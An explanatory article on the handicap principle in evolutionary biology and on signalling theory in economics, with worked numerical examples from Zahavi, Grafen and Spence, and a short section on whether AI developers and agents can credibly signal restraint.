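# The handicap principle controversy and costly signals of AI trustworthiness

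## Why a signal can be believed

The handicap principle holds that animals can rely on one another's signals because those signals are costly or wasteful. Its best-known example is the peacock's train. Amotz Zahavi, an Israeli biologist, proposed the principle in 1975, and most biologists accepted it after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. Later theorists rejected it, arguing that honesty depends on what a signaller would lose by cheating, and that an honest signaller may lose little or nothing. The argument matters outside biology because economists, and more recently people who study artificial intelligence (AI), also need to know when a signal can be believed.

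A sender knows something that a receiver can't see, and gains from being trusted whether or not it deserves trust. A weak job applicant wants the job as much as a strong one does. If both can say "I am good at this", the employer learns nothing from hearing it. In signalling theory, a signal is an act or trait that a sender uses to change what a receiver believes and does. A signal is honest if it lets the receiver correctly infer the sender's hidden quality, need or intention, at least on average. Honesty in this sense doesn't depend on motives, so a nestling that begs harder when it is hungrier is signalling honestly.

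### A game with two types and two signals

Suppose half the senders in a population are good and half are bad, in whatever respect the receiver cares about. Each sender knows its own type and can either give a signal or stay silent. Silence counts as the second signal, and the sender loses nothing by it. The receiver sees only that choice, then decides whether to trust the sender. The receiver gains by trusting a good sender and loses by trusting a bad one. Every sender, good or bad, values being trusted at 10.

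Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to any sender, and the signal costs a good sender 1 and a bad sender 12. If receivers trust only those who signal, a good sender gains 9 by signalling and a bad one loses 2. So only good senders signal, and receivers are right to trust only those who do. This is an equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Game theorists call it a separating equilibrium because the two types behave differently, so the signal reveals the sender's type.

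Now let the signal cost both types 8. While receivers trust whoever signals, every sender comes out 2 ahead by signalling, so everyone signals and the receiver knows no more than before. This is a pooling equilibrium: all types send the same signal and it reveals nothing. (It lasts only if receivers would sooner trust a sender picked at random than trust nobody. Otherwise they stop responding, and nobody has a reason to spend 8 any more.)

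A high cost alone does not make a signal honest. If the cost rises to 12 for both senders, neither signals, because 12 is more than trust is worth. Both pool again by staying silent, even though the signal would cost a good sender twelve times as much as in the game where signalling worked.

The general condition is a pair of inequalities. Write b for what trust is worth to a sender and c for what the signal costs it:

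b(good) > c(good) and b(bad) < c(bad)

The benefit of sending the signal is greater than its cost, c, for the good type but less than c for the bad type. Strictly, c is a marginal cost, the extra cost of sending a stronger signal instead of a weaker one. When the weaker signal is silence, which costs nothing, c is the full cost of the stronger signal.

Much of the quarrel over the handicap principle is about which of two other costs matters. The equilibrium cost is what an honest sender incurs when everyone plays their stable strategy, and in the separating game it is 1. The cost of cheating is what a sender without the quality would incur, at once or later, for giving the signal. In the same game it is 12, though nobody incurs it in equilibrium.

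The equilibrium cost appears only in the first inequality, which sets an upper limit on it (10 in this game) but no lower limit. The cost can be zero or even negative. At −3, the good sender would enjoy giving the signal even with nobody watching. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) gives the example of a child who tells its parents about a good grade. Telling them has no cost or is even pleasant, and the parents can believe it because a child who invented the grade would face a worse balance of costs and benefits.

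The same paper includes a game in which equilibrium cost and marginal cost differ. The prize is 1,200 Hungarian forints. A low-quality player can send a weak signal for free or a strong one for 1,500 forints. A high-quality player receives 300 for sending the weak signal and 100 for sending the strong one. For the high-quality player, the strong signal therefore has an equilibrium cost of −100, because the player receives 100 for sending it, and a marginal cost of 200, because the weak signal would have brought in 200 more. The prize is more than this marginal cost but less than the low-quality player's 1,500, so theory predicts honesty.

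Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved the point for senders whose quality varies continuously. Their sender asks for an amount z of some resource, and the receiver does best by giving exactly ẑ to a sender of that quality. The sender's fitness is its benefit B plus a trade-off term T, which they expand as a series around the honest request:

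T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

The B′ term cancels the gain from asking for slightly more. The squared term, with ε above zero, turns any small departure into a loss. Together they keep the sender honest. Neither term contains D, the amount an honest sender loses or gains by signalling, which can be negative, zero or positive. The proof concerns small departures from an equilibrium that already exists, so it doesn't show that senders and receivers will ever reach one.

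This makes honesty hard to study in the field, because the cost that matters is the cost of deception, which honest animals don't incur. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, a paper on young birds, notes that the costs of begging might show up only if an experimenter forced chicks to beg at deceptive levels, and that chicks that have eaten enough do not beg voluntarily.

### Where the difference comes from

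The two inequalities don't explain why the bad type should do worse from signalling. There are several possible reasons, and the numbers below illustrate each one.

| Source of the difference | Trust is worth (good / bad) | Signal costs (good / bad) | Net gain from signalling (good / bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cost | 10 / 10 | 1 / 12 | 9 / −2 |
| Differential benefit | 10 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 5 / −2 |
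| Later penalty | 10 / 10 | 0 / 12 (expected) | 10 / −2 |
| Index signal | 10 / 10 | 1 / impossible | 9 / none |

A signal has a differential cost when it costs a low-quality sender more than a high-quality one. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* gives one natural reason for this. A trait has a level that is best for its owner even if no other animal sees it. If that level is higher for high-quality animals, a low-quality imitator has to move further from its own best level to match them.

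Such gaps can close. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) discusses acts such as a written apology, which used to demand real thought and which an AI system can now produce from a short prompt. If the technology lets careless writers produce the apology as easily as sincere ones, the signal stops working. If it halves the cost for everyone, some difference remains. In the game above, halving reduces the costs from 1 and 12 to 0.5 and 6, so a bad sender now gains 4 by cheating. The signal would then work only where trust is worth less than 6.

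With a differential benefit, every sender gives up the same amount to send the signal, but trust is worth more to a sender with the quality or need than to one without it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give the example of a person who wants a cooperative relationship to last, and who can therefore justify giving up more at the start than someone who plans to leave early.

A later penalty can deter lying even if the signal is free to send. Suppose a false claim is discovered three times in ten, and the liar then loses 40. The expected loss from cheating is 12, enough to deter a sender who values trust at 10. An honest sender is penalized only if somebody condemns it by mistake. A sender can arrange such a penalty for itself by posting a bond, which is money or another asset that it forfeits if its claim proves false.

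An index signal is the extreme case of a signal that is hard to fake. A physical or other constraint ties it to the quality, so a sender without the quality cannot produce it. Economists have a near equivalent in verifiable information. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of his MIT course that the messages a sender can send in these models depend on the truth, whereas in models of ordinary talk every sender can send any message. Cryptographers have designed something close to an index. In a proof-of-knowledge protocol, a party that knows a secret can always convince the checker, and a party that doesn't can succeed only with a probability that the designers can make as small as they like.

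### Spence's job market

The first formal model of this kind came from economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. Education doesn't make either more productive. A level y of education costs a less able worker y, counting money, time and stress, but costs an able worker only y/2.

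Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education is able, and pays such people 2 and everyone else 1. Applicants then choose either no education or exactly y*, since education short of y* or beyond it doesn't raise their pay. A less able worker gets no education if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1. An able worker gets y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2. So for any threshold between 1 and 2, only able workers get the education, and what the employer sees after hiring confirms its belief.

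That leaves infinitely many equilibria, some worse than others. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each able worker another 0.4, and Spence points out that such an increase doesn't improve the sorting. If the groups are equal in size, even the able workers would do better without the signal, because everyone would then earn the average wage of 1.5.

Spence's critical assumption was that signalling costs less for able people than for less able people. If education costs both groups the same, employers can't learn anything about ability from it. Everyone can still end up studying for an uninformative diploma if an employer regards people without one as less able and people with one as average. The cost difference is also not sufficient by itself. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not deter less able people, and three would cost able people more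 than they would gain from the higher wage.

None of this is a handicap principle, though writers often group Spence with Zahavi. Számadó and colleagues observe that Spence never required an honest signaller to bear a handicap, and his algebra supports them. If education level y costs the less able a₁y and the able a₂y, the threshold for the diploma must lie between 1/a₁ and 1/a₂. As a₂ approaches zero, a diploma at a fixed threshold costs the able almost nothing but remains too costly for the less able.

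### When talk is enough

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send and carries no penalty if false. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) examine when such a message should be believed. They imagine a firm, Rayco, that wants to put Sally in a demanding job if she is able and in an easier one if she is not. If an able Sally would be bored in the easier job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so much more that Sally wants it whatever her ability, Rayco can't rely on what she says.

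The two-type game belongs with that second case. If the signal costs both types nothing, a bad sender gains the full 10 by claiming to be good, so the second inequality fails. Wolitzky states the general result that no equilibrium is informative if the sender always wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions. When interests are partly shared, talk can be partly informative. An applicant who wants to seem slightly more able than she is, but doesn't want a job far beyond her, can credibly describe her ability in broad terms but not with a precise figure.

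### Quality, need and intention

Spence's job applicants signal a quality they already have. A begging nestling signals need, which naturally creates a differential benefit because food helps a hungry chick more than a full one. An intention is harder to convey because it concerns a future action, and the sender will still be free to choose otherwise. Biologists can check such signals only afterwards. According to *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, a threat should predict later escalation.

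Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a stated intention. The speaker must want the listener to believe it only if it is true, and must have a reason to carry it out if the listener believes it. For example, two partners in a joint venture each get 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. A promise to work hard fails both tests, because each partner wants the other to work hard even if they plan to slack themselves, and each does better by slacking whatever the other does.

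A promise can be worth keeping if it is believed and still fail to show what the speaker plans to do. Suppose two hunters each prefer to hunt stag if the other does too. A hunter whose promise to hunt stag is believed has every reason to keep it, but would want the other to hunt stag even while planning to catch rabbits. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought this was enough to make the promise not credible. Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk would still help a good deal.

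Restraint, the disposition to give up gain when safety requires it, combines the difficulties of signaling quality and intention. Like ability, it is a standing trait, but it shows only in future conduct. It may change under new owners or a stronger competitor, so a sacrifice made today is mainly evidence of a company's present restraint. When safety requires little sacrifice, companies with and without restraint behave alike, so a long clean record may reflect only this pooling. Spence built his model for people who enter a market too seldom to earn a reputation and use a costly signal instead. A large company is in its market every day, but if safety requires a large sacrifice only once in ten years, its reputation for restraint will rest on very little evidence. The standard game also assumes that the company knows its own type, which may not be true.

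For AI, the hidden types are a careful developer, which will show restraint when it is expensive, and a careless one, which will not. Both gain if regulators, customers and rivals believe they are careful, so a bare statement of good intentions is cheap talk. A developer might hope to be more convincing by submitting to outside audits, limiting what its models can do, spending heavily on safety or accepting legal liability in advance. To be credible, each of these signals would have to cost a careless developer more than it stands to gain by sending it. Possibly none of them meets this test, and the only credible evidence is evidence that a careless developer cannot produce at any price. The same question arises for AI agents, systems that act on someone's behalf with little supervision, when they have to convince a person or another agent that they will show restraint.

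## The peacock's tail and Zahavi's handicap principle

Darwin explained the peacock's train by female choice. A male with a long train may die sooner, but he wins more or better mates while he lives. Darwin didn't explain why females would prefer such males, but in 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher offered an answer. Long trains may at first have been associated with good health, so females that preferred them did well. The preference could then reinforce itself, because females that chose long-trained males had long-trained sons, which other females preferred in turn. Eventually, long-trained males no longer had to be healthier than their rivals to attract mates.

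In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) thought that such a preference couldn't last. Females judge males by voice, colour, movement and form together. A female who chose by one exaggerated feature unrelated to quality would end up with a worse mate than females who ignored it. So the train had to be connected with quality somehow, and Zahavi proposed that it was connected by making survival harder. Brilliant plumes make a peacock easier for predators to see, and long ones make it harder for him to get away. A male who survives with a large train has therefore passed a test, which is harder the larger his train is.

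Zahavi conceded that a female would do better with an equally good male who had no train, but she can't tell which trainless males are as good. She therefore accepts a handicapped mate, and sons who will inherit the handicap, in return for some assurance about quality. Zahavi expected females to keep this preference as long as the benefit of that assurance outweighed the harm from the handicap.

He interpreted many other displays in the same way. Kittiwakes, gulls that nest on cliffs, fight fiercely over the centre of the colony while well-protected sites elsewhere stay empty. Birds in the centre also breed more successfully, so Zahavi suggested that a bird proves its quality to a mate by winning a place there. He offered such cases as another way to look at known facts and said they were not proof.

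### The survival arithmetic

In a hypothetical group of 100 young males, half are vigorous and half are weak. Without a tail, 80% of the vigorous males and 40% of the weak ones live long enough to breed. Every male then grows a tail of some kind.

| | Vigorous survivors (out of 50) | Weak survivors (out of 50) | Vigorous share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tail | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Tail that halves every male's survival | 20 | 10 | 67% |
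| Tail that cuts survival to 60% and 10% | 30 | 5 | 86% |

Zahavi's claim that a harder test leaves better males is false in the middle row. The tail there kills half the males who would otherwise have bred, but a tailed survivor is exactly as likely to be vigorous as a tailless one, so a female learns nothing about a male's vigor from his tail.

The other tail works because it reduces survival proportionally more among weak males. Vigorous males keep three quarters of their former survival and weak males keep one quarter, so the odds that a survivor is vigorous triple, from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1. A tail can work even if it kills as many vigorous males as weak ones, as long as the weak males lose a larger share of their former survivors. For example, a tail that lowered survival by 20 percentage points in both groups would leave 30 vigorous survivors and 10 weak ones, raising the vigorous share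 of survivors from about 67% to 75%.

Even when a tail is informative, choosing a male who has one may leave a female with fewer surviving offspring, because her sons inherit it. Suppose, generously, that all offspring are as vigorous as their father and that only sons grow his tail. If a female picks a male with the 60%-and-10% tail, her sons have on average a 53% chance of surviving to breed, compared with 67% for the sons of a tailless male. Her daughters have a 74% chance, compared with 67% for a tailless male's daughters, but the average over both sexes is still lower, at 64% against 67%.

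The result reverses with different numbers. If the tail cut vigorous males' survival only to 78%, and weak males' to 10% as before, even her sons would be better off, at 70%. So we can't tell from examples like these whether the preference would spread.

### What the early models found

In *Sexual Selection and the Handicap Principle* (1976), the British biologist Maynard Smith made the same complaint about verbal arguments and ran a computer simulation. His simulated animals had three relevant genes. One improved survival in both sexes, another gave males a tail, and the third made females mate only with tailed males. The tail reduced a vigorous male's survival by a fraction t and a weak male's by a fraction ut. When u is 1, both lose the same share, as in the middle row of the table. In the bottom row, t is one quarter and u is 3.

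Maynard Smith had to exclude Fisher's process, in which tailed males get extra matings simply because many females already prefer tails. When one female in five was choosy and u was 1, so that the tail revealed nothing, tails and choosiness both spread if t was 0.2 or less and declined if it was 0.3 or more. To test Zahavi's idea separately, he started with only one choosy female in a thousand and tried a wide range of values for t, u and the disadvantage of being weak. The genes for tails and for choosiness declined every time.

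In the one exception Maynard Smith found, sons don't inherit the tail, and choosiness spreads whenever u is above 1 because the female gets the information without passing on the burden. He thought it would be special pleading to assume that vigour is inherited in the ordinary way and tails are not. But he warned against concluding that the handicap principle could never work, since it might work under different assumptions.

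*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019), a hostile review of the controversy, describes other modellers' results, which were also unfavourable. Davis and O'Donald (1976) found that choosy females suffered because their offspring carried the costly trait, and that any advantage from choosing soon disappeared. Bell (1978) also found that the handicap failed by itself, though it could alter the course of Fisher's runaway process. Kirkpatrick (1986) worked through several genetic models and concluded that "the handicap mechanism does not work".

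Richard Dawkins objected that if females benefit from a male's handicap because it is a handicap, selection ought to produce males with one leg and one eye. Darwin had allowed that females might favour a costly trait despite its cost, as long as it brought in enough matings, but Zahavi made the cost the reason for the trait. Zahavi could partly answer the objection, because he required the handicap to cost a female less than she gained from a tested mate, and to test something that mattered in the life of the species. A missing leg could easily fail the first requirement. Dawkins's objection is still a good one against the view that cost alone makes a male worth choosing.

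Andrew Pomiankowski reached a less negative verdict in his 1987 paper *Sexual Selection: The Handicap Principle Does Work -- Sometimes*. He found that handicaps and the preference for them could escalate together under either of two conditions. The first was that the effects of the tail and of the genes for vigour combined in some way other than multiplication, the case where u is 1 and every male loses the same share. The second was that the trait directly revealed whether a male had good genes. In either case the preference had to be fairly common already, so the handicap principle couldn't explain by itself how the preference got started.

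Penn and Számadó say that none of the models of Zahavi's original argument supported it, which is fair for the models of the 1970s but too strong for the later literature. Siller (1997), in the Oxford thesis *Strategically Developed Phenotypes and the Evolution of Signals*, built three models in which a fixed handicap of Zahavi's kind could work without help from Fisher's process, under assumptions he considered reasonable. Noble, in *When Does the Handicap Principle Work*, got a similar result from an evolutionary simulation and questioned the assumptions of an earlier model in which the fixed handicap had failed. The original mechanism is therefore possible, but only under conditions that Zahavi never stated, and these models are not evidence that it operated in peacocks.

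### A display that follows the male's condition

Zahavi saw little value in models of this kind. In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith described him as "an in principle non-modeller" who trusted only verbal and intuitive arguments. But Zahavi answered his critics in a short 1977 letter that changed the theory.

Zahavi (1977), in *The Cost of Honesty*, pointed out that young, weak and non-breeding animals often grow smaller ornaments than breeding animals, or none at all. In the early models, males inherited their tails, which then killed some of them. An alternative is that each male grows only as large an ornament as his condition allows. Zahavi thought it reasonable to assume that an ornament of a given size harms a high-quality male less. A male who grows a larger ornament than his condition allows then suffers for it, while honest males may suffer very little.

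Suppose the tail cuts survival from 80% to 60% for vigorous males and from 40% to 10% for weak ones, and that males who survive to breed get two mates if they have the tail and one if they don't. A vigorous male can then expect 1.2 matings with the tail (0.6 × 2) and 0.8 without it, while a weak male can expect 0.2 with it and 0.4 without it. Selection will therefore favour males that grow the tail only when they are vigorous. Every tailed male will then be vigorous, whereas if equal numbers of vigorous and weak males grew the tail, 86% of the tailed survivors would be. Females will also be able to identify vigorous males without the tail first killing weak ones.

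This holds as long as the tail multiplies a male's matings by more than 4/3 and less than 4. Below that range, even vigorous males do better without the tail, and above it, weak males grow one too. The tail that halves everybody's survival has no such range, because both kinds of male grow it if it more than doubles their matings and neither does if it less than doubles them.

Zahavi added a genetic example in which the test is close to perfect. Animals with one copy each of two versions of a gene, A and a, are the best mates. AA animals are somewhat worse, and aa animals can mate but fail to reproduce. If a marker killed aa animals and only slightly harmed the others, a female could be sure that a mate with the marker wasn't aa. The marker would stay useful because Aa parents keep producing aa offspring.

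### One theory or two?

Penn and Számadó argue that the 1977 letter contains a different theory and that biologists have confused the two ever since. In the original theory, poor males die from carrying the ornament and good ones survive, whereas in the later one males adjust how much ornament they grow to their own quality. Selection favours those that grow it with the least damage to themselves. Good males carry ornaments in spite of the damage, as Darwin thought, and the process doesn't require waste.

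In this example, the original and later theories make opposite predictions about whether ornamented males survive better than others. Suppose half the young males inherit the tail regardless of their vigour, as in the original theory. If 60% of vigorous males and 10% of weak ones survive with the tail, an average of 35% of tailed males live to breed, against 60% of tailless ones. If only vigorous males grow the tail, as in the later theory, 60% of tailed males live, against 40% of tailless ones. Penn and Számadó report that males with larger sexual ornaments often do survive better, which is awkward for the 1975 argument but expected if ornaments depend on condition.

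Sympathisers thought there was a single theory, which had become clearer. In 1978 the mathematician Ilan Eshel defended the adjusted display as a version of the handicap principle, which led Maynard Smith to admit that he had been too dogmatic. Nur and Hasson worked out how large an ornament a male in good or poor condition should grow, using deer antlers and birds' tails as examples. They expected the males with the most mates to also survive best. They thought the handicap principle had always meant this, and blamed the quarrel on other people's misreadings.

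Their view is stronger than Penn and Számadó allow. Zahavi subtitled his letter "Further Remarks on the Handicap Principle" and kept calling the ornaments handicaps, so he evidently thought he was still discussing the same idea. Both versions also require the tail to harm weak males more than strong ones. Siller adds a reason why fixed handicaps would be unstable. If males grow the same tail whatever their condition, a gene that shrinks it in weak males and enlarges it in strong ones will spread, so evolution would tend to replace fixed handicaps with adjusted ones.

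Grafen's 1990 model, which won over most of the critics, was a model of adjusted displays. But the name "handicap principle" led many biologists to take it as support for the claim that signals are honest because they are wasteful. The survival tables don't support that claim, since females learn nothing from the wasteful tail in the middle row.

### Waste, and Veblen's leisure class

Zahavi came to emphasise waste even more. In 1987 he correctly stated the condition about cheating, that a reliable signal costs a cheater more than it costs an honest animal. But ten years later, in a book with his wife Avishag Zahavi, he wrote that the waste itself "is just what makes the advertisement reliable". They argued that signals evolve by a special process, "signal selection", which favours waste, while ordinary natural selection favours efficiency. They applied the principle to signals of every kind,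 including those between the cells of one body.

Penn and Számadó complain that Zahavi never explained how signal selection works and only renamed the problem. Siller, whose work on fixed handicaps is much friendlier to Zahavi, also found no theoretical justification for separating signal selection from natural selection. It's hard to see what the separation would add. Natural selection already favors a peacock whose train lowers his chance of survival but brings him more than enough extra matings to compensate, and the train looks wasteful only if we consider survival and ignore offspring.

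Zahavi also held that honest signallers bear an extra cost beyond what it takes to convey the message. Nobody has said how to measure this extra cost. If a peahen judges a peacock by how much he has put into his train, the whole investment is the message, so a biologist can't divide it into necessary and wasteful parts.

In 1899, the economist Thorstein Veblen made a similar argument about people in *The Theory of the Leisure Class*. He held that the rich gain esteem by displaying their wealth, and that consumption earns a reputation only if it is conspicuous and wasteful. Penn and Számadó consider this virtually identical to Zahavi's idea and find the same gap in it. A rich man could prove his wealth equally well by buying useful things that the poor can't afford, so Veblen hadn't explained why the purchases should be useless. Veblen was uneasy about the word "waste" and admitted that such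 spending might serve the person who did it.

In a post on an economics blog, *Conspicuous consumption as a handicap*, Collins imagines a rich man and a poor man who buy the same BMW. The rich man pays for it outright, but the poor man takes out a loan, runs up his credit card and pawns his watch, so he also pays interest and the price of getting the watch back. Given this differential cost, the car would reveal just as much about its owner's wealth if he drove it to work every day and got full value out of it.

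### Does the train burden a peacock?

Zahavi wrote, without offering measurements, that the peacock's plumes were "obviously" harmful to survival. He also assumed that peahens are attracted to large trains, but field studies have had conflicting results. Marion Petrie and her colleagues studied peafowl in an English park around 1990 and found that males with more eyespots in their trains got more matings, and that removing eyespots lowered a male's success. Takahashi and colleagues (2008) followed a free-ranging population in Japan for seven years and found no sign that peahens preferred more elaborate trains. If the Japanese result is typical, females there aren't using the train to test males. The two populations may also differ, for instance in how much the males' trains vary.

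Experiments on movement cast doubt on the idea that the peacock's train is an obvious burden. Askew (2014) compared peacocks' take-off performance before and after removing the train and detected no difference. Thavarajah and colleagues (2016) found that the train didn't increase the energy peacocks used when walking and running. Penn and Számadó count both among the studies that contradict the assumption that signals are very costly to produce.

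These results don't show that the train is harmless to the peacock, because tests of take-off and running don't measure the burden of growing new feathers or the danger of being conspicuous. That danger was half of Zahavi's argument about the peacock. The results also count much more heavily against the 1975 theory than the 1977 one. The 1975 theory needs the train to work as a deadly test, so it should seriously burden the males who carry it. A healthy peacock may hardly notice his train if males grow trains to suit their condition, as the 1977 theory proposes. The movement experiments used birds with trains they had grown themselves, so they couldn't measure the cost of cheating, which here is the burden that a strong peacock's train would place on a weak peacock.

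## Grafen's 1990 model of honest advertising

In *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, Grafen (1990) presented the model that won most biologists over to Zahavi. The model centers on the burden that a strong male's ornament would place on a weak male. It treats the adjusted displays of Zahavi's 1977 letter as a game in which males decide how much to advertise and females decide how to interpret the advertising. Grafen looked for an equilibrium between the two strategies.

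### Two rules that fit each other

Each male has a quality, q, which he can't change and females can't see. He chooses a level of advertising, a, from which females estimate his quality as p. He "chooses" only in the sense that natural selection could have given males of his quality a different level. His fitness, w(a, p, q), can depend on all three quantities, and a female does best when p equals q.

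In Grafen's model, w₁ is the change in a male's fitness when he advertises slightly more and females' opinion of him stays the same, and w₂ is the change when their opinion rises slightly and his advertising stays the same. Grafen assumes that advertising lowers fitness, so w₁ is negative, and that a higher rating raises it, so w₂ is positive. His critical assumption is that the ratio −w₁/w₂ is smaller for better males, meaning that they lose less fitness by advertising relative to what they gain from a higher rating. That can happen because they lose less by advertising or because they gain more from being believed.

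Suppose females rate males by a rule P(a). A male who advertises slightly more changes his fitness by w₁ directly, and by w₂ times the improvement in his rating, P′(a). At his best level the loss and the gain cancel:

w₁ + P′(a)w₂ = 0, so P′(a) = −w₁/w₂

For females to infer quality correctly, a male who advertises at level a must have quality P(a). Substituting P(a) for both p and q on the right-hand side gives an equation that determines the females' whole rule, given its starting value.

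In Grafen's model, the worst male advertises at the minimum level. If he advertised more, females would never see the levels just below his. Grafen assumes they would rate a male at an unseen level as they rate males at the nearest level they know, so the worst male could advertise slightly less, reduce the burden on himself and keep the same rating.

Under the assumption about the ratio, all the other males then do best by advertising at the level that reveals their quality. A male who advertises at a level typical of worse males would gain by advertising slightly more, because he loses less by it than they do, and one who advertises at a level typical of better males would gain by cutting back.

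### A worked example

Grafen illustrates the model with the fitness function

w = p^r q^a

Here q, which is between 0 and 1, is a male's chance of surviving with minimal advertising, which Grafen sets at a = 1. His chance of surviving at advertising level a is q^a, which falls as a increases. The other factor, p^r, is proportional to the number of mates he gets if he survives. A larger r means females favour highly rated males more strongly.

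For this function −w₁/w₂ is −p ln q / r, which falls as q rises, as the model requires. Setting both p and q equal to P gives P′ = −P ln P / r. If the worst male has quality q₀, the solution is

A(q) = 1 + r ln(ln q₀ / ln q)

When r = 1 and q₀ = 0.2, males of quality 0.5 advertise at 1.84, which lowers their survival from 50% to 28%. Males of quality 0.8 advertise at 2.98, which lowers their survival from 80% to 51%. The table gives the fitness of three males, each at his own level of advertising and at the levels of the other two.

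| Male's own quality | Advertises at 1.00, rated 0.2 | Advertises at 1.84, rated 0.5 | Advertises at 2.98, rated 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.139 | 0.102 |
| 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.331 | 0.412 |

Every male does best at the level of advertising that reveals his true quality. Raising the level from 1.84 to 2.98 gives any male 1.6 times as many mates. But a male of quality 0.5 keeps only 46% of his chance of survival, so his fitness falls by about a quarter. A male of quality 0.8 keeps 78% of his, so his fitness rises by about a quarter.

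Males advertise more when females are choosier. If r is 3 instead of 1, males of quality 0.5 advertise at 3.53 and survive only 9% of the time, less than half as often as the worst males. They still have nearly seven times the worst males' fitness, because those that survive get about 16 times as many mates as the worst males that survive. The best males survive 21% of the time, so males of middling quality survive least. Grafen therefore warned biologists against testing for costs by checking whether males with larger signals do worse in some component of fitness, since those males also differ in quality.

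The lower the quality of the worst males, the more every other male has to advertise. As Grafen put it, "Low-life competition uses up a lot of advertizing space." With r back at 1, if the lowest quality, q₀, falls from 0.2 to 0.01, a male of quality 0.5 has to advertise at 2.89, and his survival falls from 28% to 13%, although his own quality is the same. Each male has to advertise enough to make imitation unprofitable for males just below him, and there are now more levels below him. As q₀ approaches zero, advertising increases without limit.

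### Honest, costly, and costlier for worse males

Grafen also proved the converse. He assumed a stable signalling system in which males gain from a higher rating and better males advertise more. He then proved that females must infer quality correctly, that w₁ must be negative for males at their equilibrium levels of advertising, and that −w₁/w₂ must be smaller for better males, at least near the equilibrium. He summarised these results as honesty, cost and greater cost for worse males, and concluded that any character that signals quality must be a handicap.

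The first two results have a simple explanation. If females were misreading the signal, selection would favour females who read it differently. If a male could raise his rating by advertising more at no cost, he would already be doing so.

Grafen limited these conclusions to what he called persuasive signals, where the sender always gains from a higher rating. Worker honey bees whose shared mother mated only once have no conflict of interest when they signal to each other about the hive's temperature, so he expected their signals to be clear and to take little effort. He suggested that the model might fit the roaring of red deer, the begging of nestlings and the high leaps of antelopes fleeing a lion, but added that zoologists can't settle such questions by reasoning alone.

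Grafen also allowed for some cheating. In the basic model, quality alone determines how much fitness a male loses by advertising, so nobody can gain by exaggerating. If a second group of males loses much less fitness by advertising than other males of the same quality, they will advertise more, and females will overrate them. Females adjust by rating all males a little lower at each level of advertising, including the honest ones. The system can survive as long as the signal is still honest on average, but too many cheats would destroy it.

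### The critics change their minds

Richard Dawkins read the model before publication and withdrew his objection in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*, where he warned that biologists could no longer use common sense to rule out "theories of almost limitless craziness". In *A flip-flop should be no handicap*, Dawkins (2008) explained that he had thought that if a male gains prestige by bearing a high cost, a rival can gain more by bearing a higher one. He expected this escalation to continue until the cost cancelled the whole benefit.

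The example shows why it doesn't. A male of quality 0.5 would have a fitness of 0.100 if he advertised only at the minimum, and advertising more raises it to 0.139. If he advertised more than better males do, he would lose more in survival than he gained in matings. A male of quality 0.8 only has to advertise enough to deter weaker males, so he keeps much of the benefit.

Penn and Számadó report that Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi at a Royal Society meeting. He explained his change of mind to Dawkins in a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *How Alan Grafen proves Zahavi's Handicap principle in sexual selection*. He compared Grafen's males to suitors buying engagement rings from a jeweller who charges poorer customers more. He said his own model had assumed the same cost for good and bad males because he didn't think Zahavi had said anything else.

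This recollection is not quite right, since his 1976 simulation included tails that harmed weak males more than vigorous ones. But it didn't let males adjust their tails to their condition. The difference matters because Grafen's 1990 model did not vindicate the fixed tail of Zahavi's 1975 paper. Grafen himself said that advertising would certainly not spread in his game if males had to advertise regardless of their quality.

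The evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed calling the handicap principle the "Zahavi–Grafen Principle", because Grafen had made sense of papers that Hamilton found extremely vague. Penn and Számadó point out that biologists accepted the principle because of a model and the eminent people who endorsed it, without new evidence from animals. Grafen had shown that costly honest signals were possible, and so that Zahavi's idea was not absurd. Spence's job-market model, published seventeen years earlier, had much the same structure as Grafen's.

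### Marginal cost and total cost

Penn and Számadó accept the model as sound Darwinian theory but deny that it supports the handicap principle. They say Grafen drew conclusions about the total cost to honest males, although his equations constrain only marginal costs. They argue that he obtained a positive total cost only by adding the outside assumption that the worst signallers incur no cost.

One of Grafen's own remarks can be used to test this charge. He noted that too short a tail would hinder a peacock's balance and flight, so the minimum level of advertising is a short, useful tail rather than no tail. Suppose that a male with no tail survives half as often as a male with the shortest useful tail. In the example with r = 1, a male of quality 0.5 would survive 25% of the time with no tail, 50% with the shortest useful tail and 28% with the tail he grows to attract females. That tail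 lowers his chance of survival by 22 percentage points compared with the shortest useful tail, but raises it by 3 points compared with no tail. The fitness table stays the same, because every male in it has at least the shortest useful tail.

So Penn and Számadó are right that the equations don't determine whether an honest signal has a positive equilibrium cost, because the answer depends on what we compare the signal with. But they go too far in calling Grafen's second and third results incorrect. His proofs about w₁ and the ratio are correct for marginal costs, and he claimed more than that only when he described the results in words.

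The marginal result also implies that every male above the bottom advertises more than would suit him if no female were watching, and that this excess lowers his fitness. If w₁ is negative at his chosen level, he would be slightly better off advertising less, provided his rating stayed the same. The argument requires that males can vary their advertising by small amounts, so it doesn't apply to the game with only two signals, where a good sender might enjoy signalling for its own sake.

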